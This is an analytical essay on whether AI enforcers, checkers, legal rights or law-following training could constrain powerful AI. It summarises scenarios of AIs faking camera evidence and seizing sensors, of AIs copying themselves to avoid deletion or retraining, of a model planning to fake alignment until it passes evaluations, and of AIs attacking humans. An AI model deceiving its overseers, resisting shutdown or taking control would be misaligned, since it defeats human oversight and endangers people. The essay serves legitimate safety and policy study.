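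A bias of a few points wouldn't save an obvious offender, although it might decide some close cases. Shared mistakes look more serious. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with those of 100 people. All nine models disagreed with the human majority on 5.1% of the questions. If their mistakes had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one of the 1,000. By Kohli's measure, the nine models were equivalent to about two independent ones.

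That 5.1% is close to the invented figure in the example of the three checkers, but partly by luck. People disagree on many of the questions, so some of the "mistakes" may be reasonable opinions.

Better models don't seem to solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even if they came from different companies. When one model graded another, it also marked their shared mistakes as correct, which can look like favouritism. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more alike.

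Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged 91–93% of cases correctly on one test, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same company.

Combining strong models with weak ones helped. Six leading models were worth only 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small open-weight models raised this to 3.8. The larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for the GPT, Claude and Grok judges on their own. But on a harder set of safety questions, the larger panel was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68% for those three. So an old, cheap model might still be worth keeping as a second opinion even if a police force no longer trusted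 it to work alone.

### Would a narrower job make the enforcer safer?

An enforcing AI doesn't need all the offender's abilities. Software that looks for suspicious patterns in bids for public contracts doesn't need to be able to hire people or fly a police drone. If it can only alert an investigator, even an unaligned detector can do little worse than miss some cartels and raise false alarms.

But a goal that sounds narrow may still leave an AI a lot of freedom. Donald Hobson gives an example in a comment on Clarke's *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (2020). If a government tells a law-enforcement AI to reduce crime and lets it choose the methods, the AI might begin with education programmes and cuts in lead pollution, but Hobson sees no sharp line between these and using nanotechnology to rewire people's brains.

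His example involves an extremely capable AI that nobody has limited to ordinary methods, so it isn't a good objection to a detector that can only send alerts. It is a better objection to using AI to stop offenders, because an AI that had to chase a fast-moving agent across other people's computers and bank accounts would need broad powers and a broad understanding of the world, and the police would again have to trust it.

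### Is it easier to check than to do?

If checking is generally easier than doing, a weak aligned AI could police a strong unaligned one. An auditor, for example, can notice that $1m is missing without being clever enough to have stolen it.

Suppose an unaligned agent does a company's accounts for $100 a day, and an aligned agent would cost $1,000 for the same work. No company would hire the aligned agent. But if checking the accounts takes a twentieth of the work, an aligned checker costs $50 a day, which a regulator could charge to the company. The aligned AI can therefore enforce the law despite being ten times less efficient. For offences that leave a clear trace, this is a good answer to the claim that the enforcer must be either too weak or untrustworthy.

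Using AI for enforcement works less well when nobody can say what a good result looks like. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) discusses this problem in alignment research, where many tasks have no clear criteria for success and human judgement is systematically flawed. AI systems doing this research could produce convincing but wrong safety assessments without trying to deceive anyone. A regulator that used AI to decide whether a developer's safety plan was adequate would face much the same difficulty.

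Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* describes a society that relies on checking results, because AI systems run its factories, investment funds and armies, and their decisions become too complicated for people to judge. Early on, an AI adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with the auditors who value its output. People respond sensibly by penalising AI systems for frauds discovered later, auditing the auditors and installing more cameras. Automated regulators and police build a surveillance system to trace drones that criminals might otherwise use anonymously. The system keeps cities fairly safe, but no human really understands how it works.

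Every AI in the story is unaligned. Each one wants its results to look good to the people who will eventually judge them, and for a long time this motive is almost as useful as honesty. If preventing a theft costs $1,000 and faking the footage from a hundred cameras costs $1m, an AI that wants good footage will prevent the theft. But the AI systems also build the cameras and their networks, so faking the evidence gets easier. Human investigators can still take a factory apart, but they can't tell whether its machines make widgets or weapons. Eventually the AI systems seize the sensors and stop or kill anyone who might intervene, while continuing to report that everything is fine.

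Christiano said this scenario assumed a harder alignment problem, a more competent society, and a worse outcome than he expected. He also thought the situation would be significantly less scary if AI progressed much more slowly, because people would have more time to solve these problems. The lesson for an enforcer that checks results is that it needs evidence the AI being checked can't control. For example, an auditor can check a company's accounts against its bank balance only if the company's AI can't change what the bank reports.

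### Separate enforcers in separate institutions

A government that doesn't fully trust any one AI could use several. The police, the courts and a public audit office could each buy a system from a different developer, with different officials in control of each. The minister with 200 political targets might control the police system but not the one the audit office uses to review dropped cases. Unaligned AIs would also find it harder to conspire, because the systems don't normally communicate.

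Separate institutions would be less effective at preventing shared mistakes. They might all choose the same leading model, and Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that even three rival models would make many of the same mistakes. Officials would do better to choose systems by comparing their mistakes than by comparing their developers.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to find such mistakes. A regulator could plant 100 fake violations in its data. About five would get past all three checkers with the shared flaw, and the chance that at least one would do so is above 99%. If the checkers' mistakes were independent, that chance would be below 10%. The test could therefore reveal the flaw if officials planted the right kind of violation, but they are unlikely to plant one that nobody has imagined. An unaligned checker might also recognise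 the fakes and report them while ignoring real violations.

### An AI that only predicts

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different kind of enforcer in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, published in February 2025. Their "Scientist AI" would have no goals and take no actions in the world. One part would develop theories to explain its observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Bengio and his colleagues suggest using it as a guardrail for AI agents. It would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and a simple rule would block the action if that chance was too high.

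Investigators could ask a predictor with no goals how likely it is that a set of payments conceals a bribe. Such a system would have no interest in lenient rules for AI and no reason to protect the agent it was judging. If researchers could build one as capable as the agents, the police would not have to choose between a weak enforcer and an untrustworthy one. But the researchers would have to make sure that the predictor hadn't acquired goals during training, which is itself an alignment problem, though perhaps an easier one.

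The predictor could still be wrong. Suppose a trade would earn an agent $50 but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1m of damage. The expected damage is $100, so a sensible rule would block the trade. If the predictor wrongly put the chance at 1 in 30,000, the expected damage would come out at about $33 and the trade would go ahead. A predictor that learned from much the same data as the agent might make the same mistake. A corrupt minister asking about his opponents would also get answers as accurate as anyone else's.

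Somebody also has to act on the predictions. If officials connected the predictor to a program that automatically did whatever it rated most likely to stop crime, they would have built an agent after all. If they left every decision to a person, a fast agent could finish its crime before anyone had read the prediction. A guardrail avoids this delay by blocking actions before they happen, and governments could require banks and server companies to use one. An unaligned agent on stolen hardware wouldn't have a guardrail of its own, so the police would still need a way to find it and shut it down.

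## Could law bind powerful AI without superior force behind it?

Pensioners couldn't win a fight against everyone of working age, but in most countries they keep their homes and savings. Younger people uphold the laws that protect pensioners because they depend on the same laws. If something similar could protect humans from AI, humans might not need police who could overpower it. Some writers hope humans could share a legal system with AI. Others would give AI reasons to trade with humans, or build it to obey the law.

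### Sharing a legal system with AI

Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that people should care less about robots' values than about whether robots keep the law. He asked his readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. They would want somewhere with little theft or violence, where goods were cheap and people would pay for their skills. Few would look for a place where everyone was short, stupid and sickly, or consult a survey of the inhabitants' values. Hanson thinks people should choose robots in much the same way, because what robots want doesn't matter much to anyone else if they mostly get it by trading.

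Robots might eventually be so capable that humans would have few skills worth selling. Hanson compares this to choosing a country to retire in. Humans would live on what they already owned, which could buy them a comfortable life in such a rich economy. But his argument depends on the robots keeping the peace with humans under the same law they use among themselves.

Because of this condition, humans might not need to be strong. Suppose AIs run the world economy and humans own 2% of it. The AIs could raise their share from 98% to 100% by stealing everything humans have. But if the theft made them trust one another's property rights less, and this cut output by 3%, they would end up poorer. With the same 3% loss, theft would make the AIs richer if humans owned 20%, so humans might be safer with a smaller share.

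The AIs might also rob humans without losing trust in one another. Yudkowsky has argued that twenty superintelligent AIs with different goals would naturally cooperate with one another and leave humans out, because humans couldn't understand the AIs' code well enough to take part in their agreements. If so, the AIs in the example would lose nothing by stealing, and even 2% would be worth taking.

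Hanson's condition is also his best answer to this objection. If humans and AIs held shares in the same companies and sued in the same courts, it would be hard to cancel the humans' claims without casting doubt on the AIs' own. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites a historical case that partly supports him. The Portuguese Inquisition targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent and took everything they owned. When it imprisoned a merchant, his lenders couldn't get their money back, so foreigners became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants in general.

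The Inquisition robbed a minority even though, as Hanson would predict, this hurt the wider economy. It kept the money, while merchants and lenders bore most of the cost. European settlers in North America took land from Native Americans, whose legal system was largely separate from theirs, but enforced property law among themselves, and their own deeds remained secure. An AI could probably also tell which shareholders were human, so sharing a stock exchange with AIs might not protect people for long.

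Hanson's proposal depends less on what AIs want than on the balance of power among them. AIs only have to value a stable legal system more than anything they could take from humans, but a single AI with no rivals would have no other AIs to keep the peace with. Hanson expects AI progress to be gradual and widely distributed, which would make a single dominant AI unlikely.

Even if he is right, the law would protect what people own but not their share of the world's resources. If everyone else's wealth grew at 5% a year, an AI whose wealth grew at 50% could still go from 1% of resources to half in about 13 years without stealing anything.

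### Katja Grace's reply

Katja Grace, who later co-founded the research group AI Impacts, agreed with Hanson that law would matter more than values, though she thought shared values would be better in principle. An AI that wanted you to have the things you like would be far more useful than a trading partner, whereas one that only liked the same things might compete with you for them. She suggested comparing what people gain from trade with the world economy to what they would gain if the economy's "most heartfelt wish" were to please them.

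Strangers can check for themselves whether an AI follows a simple rule, but it is much harder for them to check whether it has good values. Grace observes that it is hard to find out whether a company gave its staff proper toilet breaks, and almost impossible to find out whether its policy on toilet breaks was the best one by some popular set of values. The same goes for an AI that is cleverer than the people it deals with, since they can't predict what an AI with good values would do. The programmers who built it may know what values they tried to give it, but almost everyone else would have to take their word for it.

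Grace made an exception for an AI that gained control of everything almost at once. Nobody could then hold it to any rules, so its values would matter most. But her argument has a similar problem in Hanson's retirement era, when humans might see clearly that an AI had stolen their savings and be unable to do anything about it. Rules that are easy to check would help them only if other AIs were willing to act on violations.

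### Why each side might attack first

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, argue that today's law would push humans and advanced AI towards war. They also worked on the proposal for Algorithmic Corporations.

The law treats an AI system as its developer's property. Suppose a company's AI has goals that overlap 40% with the company's, and the company could replace it with one whose goals overlap 80%. The company will want to delete or retrain the first AI. An AI that can plan ahead will expect this and may try to prevent it, for example by copying itself onto other computers. Since the police would take the company's side, the AI has a reason to disempower them too. The company gets the benefit of replacing the AI, while everyone shares the risk that it fights back.

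Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, humans and AIs. Each can *attack*, trying to permanently disempower the other, or *ignore* the other and pursue its own goals. In each cell, the AIs' payoff comes first.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. So whatever humans do, the AIs do better by attacking, and the same is true for humans. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if they had ignored each other.

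The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. That order rests on four assumptions: the winner of a one-sided attack takes what the loser had, fighting destroys resources, attacking is better than being attacked, and two attacks destroy more than one. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit. For example, if attacking a peaceful opponent yielded only 2,500, neither side would want to attack first, though each would still attack if it expected the other to.

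The game is about AIs of "moderate" power, which could defeat humans but could also lose. Salib and Goldstein think today's systems are too weak to count, because their owners can turn them off. OpenAI did shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but only after overlooking several warnings.

Threatening these moderate AIs with punishment wouldn't help, because an AI that already expects humans to delete it loses nothing more by breaking the law.

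The government could instead forbid companies to delete their AIs but still let companies put them to work. Salib and Goldstein suppose that an obedient AI then gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AIs prefer this to the 1,000 they would get from a war, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get from leaving the AIs alone. But this peace is fragile. If attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans and obedient AIs would have only 3,999 to divide. Humans would have to give the AIs more than 1,000 to keep them obedient, leaving less than 3,000 for themselves.

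The AIs might also doubt that the promise would last, because keeping it costs humans money. If the AIs were growing stronger, humans would be tempted to attack while they could still win.

### How trade could keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the right to make contracts, which benefit both sides. Suppose a seller has some goods she values at 1, and a buyer who values them at 6 offers to pay 3. If both keep the bargain, the seller gains 2 and the buyer gains 3. Without courts, the buyer could take the goods and keep his money, or the seller could take the money and keep the goods. Neither trusts the other, so they don't trade, and both miss out on those gains. A court that makes cheats pay damages removes the reason to cheat.

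A court couldn't enforce a peace treaty between humans and AIs, because after a successful attack there might be no court left. But it could enforce a contract in which an AI designs a vaccine in exchange for computing time. AIs would also need property rights, or someone could confiscate whatever they earned. And they would need the right to sue people who deliberately damaged them. Otherwise, a customer could threaten to destroy an AI unless it agreed to his terms.

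Each trade is worth 3 to each side, while a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000. But an attack ends the trading. After 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001, so two sides that expect to trade that many times do better by staying at peace.

This doesn't rule out war. If the AIs expect humans to attack, they still do better by attacking too. Peace and war are both stable in the new game, and each side needs some assurance that the other will choose peace. Salib and Goldstein think that granting AIs rights before they become dangerous would help provide that assurance.

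The game leaves out an AI that trades for years and then attacks. In the game, an attacker ends up with a total of 5,000 whenever it strikes, but a real AI would presumably keep what it had already earned. So only the trades an AI still expects to make can discourage it from attacking.

That makes the AI's patience important. Suppose that after each trade there is a 0.1% chance the relationship ends for some other reason. The AI's expected future trades are then worth about 3,000 in total, and attacking is worth more. The chance has to be below 0.06% for peace to be worth more than 5,000. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally just mean more trades are needed. But if an AI discounts the future heavily enough, no number of trades is sufficient.

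There is some evidence that trade promotes peace among humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research by the economist Saumitra Jha, who found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other. In a randomised experiment by Jha and Moses Shayo, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. But Britain and Germany traded heavily before they went to war in 1914. These results also come from groups of people who were about equally intelligent and couldn't copy themselves.

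The terms of a peace depend on who would win a war. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than 40%. If the AIs instead had a 95% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 2%, humans could expect about 5% from fighting and the AIs about 93%, so the AIs would reject any deal that left humans more than about 7%.

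### Rights that come with duties

An AI that could earn money might use it to buy weapons or more computing power. Salib and Goldstein therefore wouldn't give AIs every right that people have, and would withhold any right to copy themselves freely, improve their own abilities or keep their activities private. If millions of copies could coordinate, they might no longer need peaceful trade with humans. The law could also bar AIs from investing in weapons or political influence, and require them to report how they use their computing power.

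Courts could fine AIs that owned property or ban them from certain markets, as with Algorithmic Corporations. Salib and Goldstein would base penalties on how far a violation moved an AI towards becoming ungovernable, since the violation might not have harmed anyone yet. But such penalties work only while the state can detect violations and is stronger than the AI. Trade may give an AI a reason to leave humans alone, but someone would still have to enforce a ban on AIs growing too powerful.

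Salib and Goldstein also want humans to remain able to inflict heavy losses in a war. One of their suggestions is an emergency system that would cripple the world's production of advanced AI chips if AIs attacked. People could do without those chips much more easily than the AIs could. Such a threat can work even for a side that expects to lose the war, so humans could be the weaker party. But they would still have to be dangerous, and the AIs would need goals that last long enough to make future trade worth waiting for. If an AI could win with almost no losses and had nothing to gain from people, rights would make no difference, and Salib and Goldstein write that "we are dead either way."

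### What if humans have little left to sell?

Humans could at first sell land, metals and other property to AIs, but they would eventually run out of property to sell. After that, peace through trade would depend on human labour.

Salib and Goldstein think people could find paid work even if AIs were better at everything. In their example, a lawyer named Alice charges $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Although Alice is twice as fast, she saves $200 by hiring Betty and spending the half hour on legal work. Economists say Betty has a *comparative advantage* in preparing tax returns.

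An AI can copy itself, so it won't run out of time as Alice does, but it could run out of chips. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. Using chips to steer repair robots would leave fewer for finding primes. The AI might therefore pay people to maintain its servers, even if its robots would do the job better. People don't need AI chips to live, so employing them would leave more chips for the search.

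This argument fails if the AI is short of energy, which people do need. Such an AI would have no reason to hire anyone if it could do the repairs with less energy than a human. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would prefer to seize the world's power supply and let humans "starve in the dark".

Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage. Suppose a person can do a repair in an hour, or a robot can do it using six minutes of chip time. If chip time is worth $2 an hour to the AI, it will pay the person no more than 20 cents, but at $1,000 an hour it might pay up to $100. Salib and Goldstein think people could become very rich if chips were valuable enough to AIs, but don't claim this is guaranteed. AIs would also have a strong reason to build more chips, which would lower the price of chip time.

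If people earned 20 cents an hour, the AI would gain very little from keeping the peace with them. Salib and Goldstein suggest stopping AIs from improving at some of the jobs that people still do better. That would require humans to enforce a rule against AIs that would make more money by breaking it. They also suggest that people could learn new skills that AIs want to buy, and that AIs would have a reason to help them learn. But a retrained worker would need to stay useful long enough to repay the cost of training, and AI might improve too fast for that.

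### Building AI to follow the law

O'Keefe and colleagues instead propose AI agents that obey the law because their developers trained them to. Their law-following AI serves its principal loyally but refuses to break the law for him. They most want to require this in government, where an official's AI agent could have power over prisoners or soldiers.

Language models can already read statutes and court decisions, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect future agents to keep track of changes in the law and consult human lawyers about hard cases. Earlier writers on law-abiding machines mostly imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code. That approach would not work for a duty such as taking "reasonable care", which depends on the circumstances.

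They would rather train AI to follow the law than train it on values its developer chose. In early 2024, Google tried to make the people in its Gemini model's pictures more diverse, and Gemini produced racially diverse German soldiers from 1943. Many critics concluded that the company was building its employees' politics into its products. Legislators make the law in public and courts settle disagreements about what it means, while ethics has no comparable institution. This public process gives the law more legitimacy in a democracy than in a dictatorship, where a law-following police agent would help enforce the dictator's laws. Even in a democracy, an agent could do a lot of harm without breaking any law.

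The proposal could also make the rest of the law easier to enforce. Suppose a million AI agents each commit one offence a year and the authorities can investigate 10,000 of them. An offender has a 1% chance of being investigated, so deterring a violation worth $10m takes a penalty of more than $1bn. If 95% of the agents never break the law, only 50,000 offences remain, the chance of investigation rises to 20%, and a penalty of just over $50m is enough. O'Keefe and colleagues add that a government that trusted most agents would have less reason to spy on the people who use them.

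### What would the agents have to learn?

O'Keefe and colleagues present law-following AI as a research programme for lawyers and computer scientists, and many of its basic questions are still open. One is which laws an agent should follow. Preventing an agent from committing murder matters far more than preventing it from jaywalking, and an agent that obeyed every law might be of little use. Many offences also depend on what the offender intended or knew, and it is unclear how a court would establish this for software.

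Researchers also have to decide how an agent should interpret an unclear law. If it relied on its own reading, it might reach a conclusion that no judge would accept, such as a tax office's agent deciding that income tax was unconstitutional and ceasing to collect it. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict what a court would decide and act on that. This would keep humans in charge as long as the judges were human, but if courts began to rely on AI, the agent might be predicting the opinion of a copy of itself.

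O'Keefe and colleagues don't expect to answer all of this in advance. They want a minimal policy that prevents the worst outcomes and that legislators and courts could then improve in the usual way.

### Could an agent fake its respect for the law?

The programme also needs training methods that work. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that current alignment methods provide no strong guarantee that AI agents will obey the law, even when developers and users both want them to. They propose allowing agents to do high-stakes work only if they first score well enough on tests.

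If an agent gets through 10,000 test cases without breaking the law, a statistician can be 95% confident that it breaks the law in fewer than about 0.03% of such cases. But at that rate, an agent that makes one decision a second could still commit up to 26 violations a day. And the calculation works only if the agent behaves the same way after the test.

Law may not be able to bind powerful AI without superior force behind it. Salib and Goldstein describe an experiment in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude to have unwanted goals. The model planned to pretend to be aligned until it had passed all its evaluations. Because this was an old model given those goals on purpose, the experiment shows that an AI can plan to fake a test but not how often ordinary training would produce one that does.

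O'Keefe and colleagues don't require an agent to have Hart's internal point of view, as long as it acts like someone who does. For most purposes this seems right, since a customer doesn't care why his agent refuses to commit fraud. But an agent that obeys because it has accepted the law as its standard behaves like one that obeys because it expects to get caught if it doesn't, until the second agent becomes strong enough to ignore the police. Testers can't safely give an agent that much power to see what it does. They could simulate the situation, but a capable agent might recognise the simulation.

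Salib and Goldstein would also use external incentives, so that a court could take money from an AI whose training had failed. This is a sensible precaution while courts can collect the money. Law-following AI is more ambitious, because an agent that had really learned to respect the law would keep obeying a state much weaker than itself. It therefore depends more on AI's motives than the other two proposals do, and less on the balance of power once the agents are running.

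### Who would choose a law-abiding agent?

Even if the training worked, some people wouldn't want a law-abiding agent. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the principal of an aligned agent may want a henchman. If a law-abiding agent earned its owner $100 a day and an unscrupulous one earned $110, many owners would be tempted by the extra $10.

Other agents could remove the temptation by refusing to deal with any agent that has no certificate of good behaviour, and O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that government agents could do this. If the unscrupulous agent lost just over 9% of its business to such refusals, its earnings would fall below $100. Refusing to deal takes no physical force, but it would have little effect on an agent that made its money by theft.

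Courts could also refuse to give legal force to what lawless AI agents do. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that anyone talked into a bad contract by such an agent should be able to cancel it. Judges could likewise set aside government orders that came from one. A company wouldn't gain much from using a lawless agent if its customers could cancel the contracts the agent made.

Their strictest idea is to build the requirement into the hardware. Apple designs iPhones so that it can control which apps people install, and chipmakers might similarly design chips that run only agents with a certificate. Legislators could begin by requiring the government to run its own agents only on such chips.

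Somebody would still have to issue the certificates, catch forgeries and punish companies that sold chips without the lock. So law-following AI still needs an enforcer, but a state wouldn't necessarily need to overpower the agents once they were running. It would need power beforehand over chipmakers and AI developers, which are few and have a lot to lose.

This is an advantage if the state acts early and most agents come from companies it can reach. Open-weight models would weaken it, because a skilled user can retrain a downloaded model to stop refusing illegal orders. The user could then run it on chips bought before the lock became compulsory.
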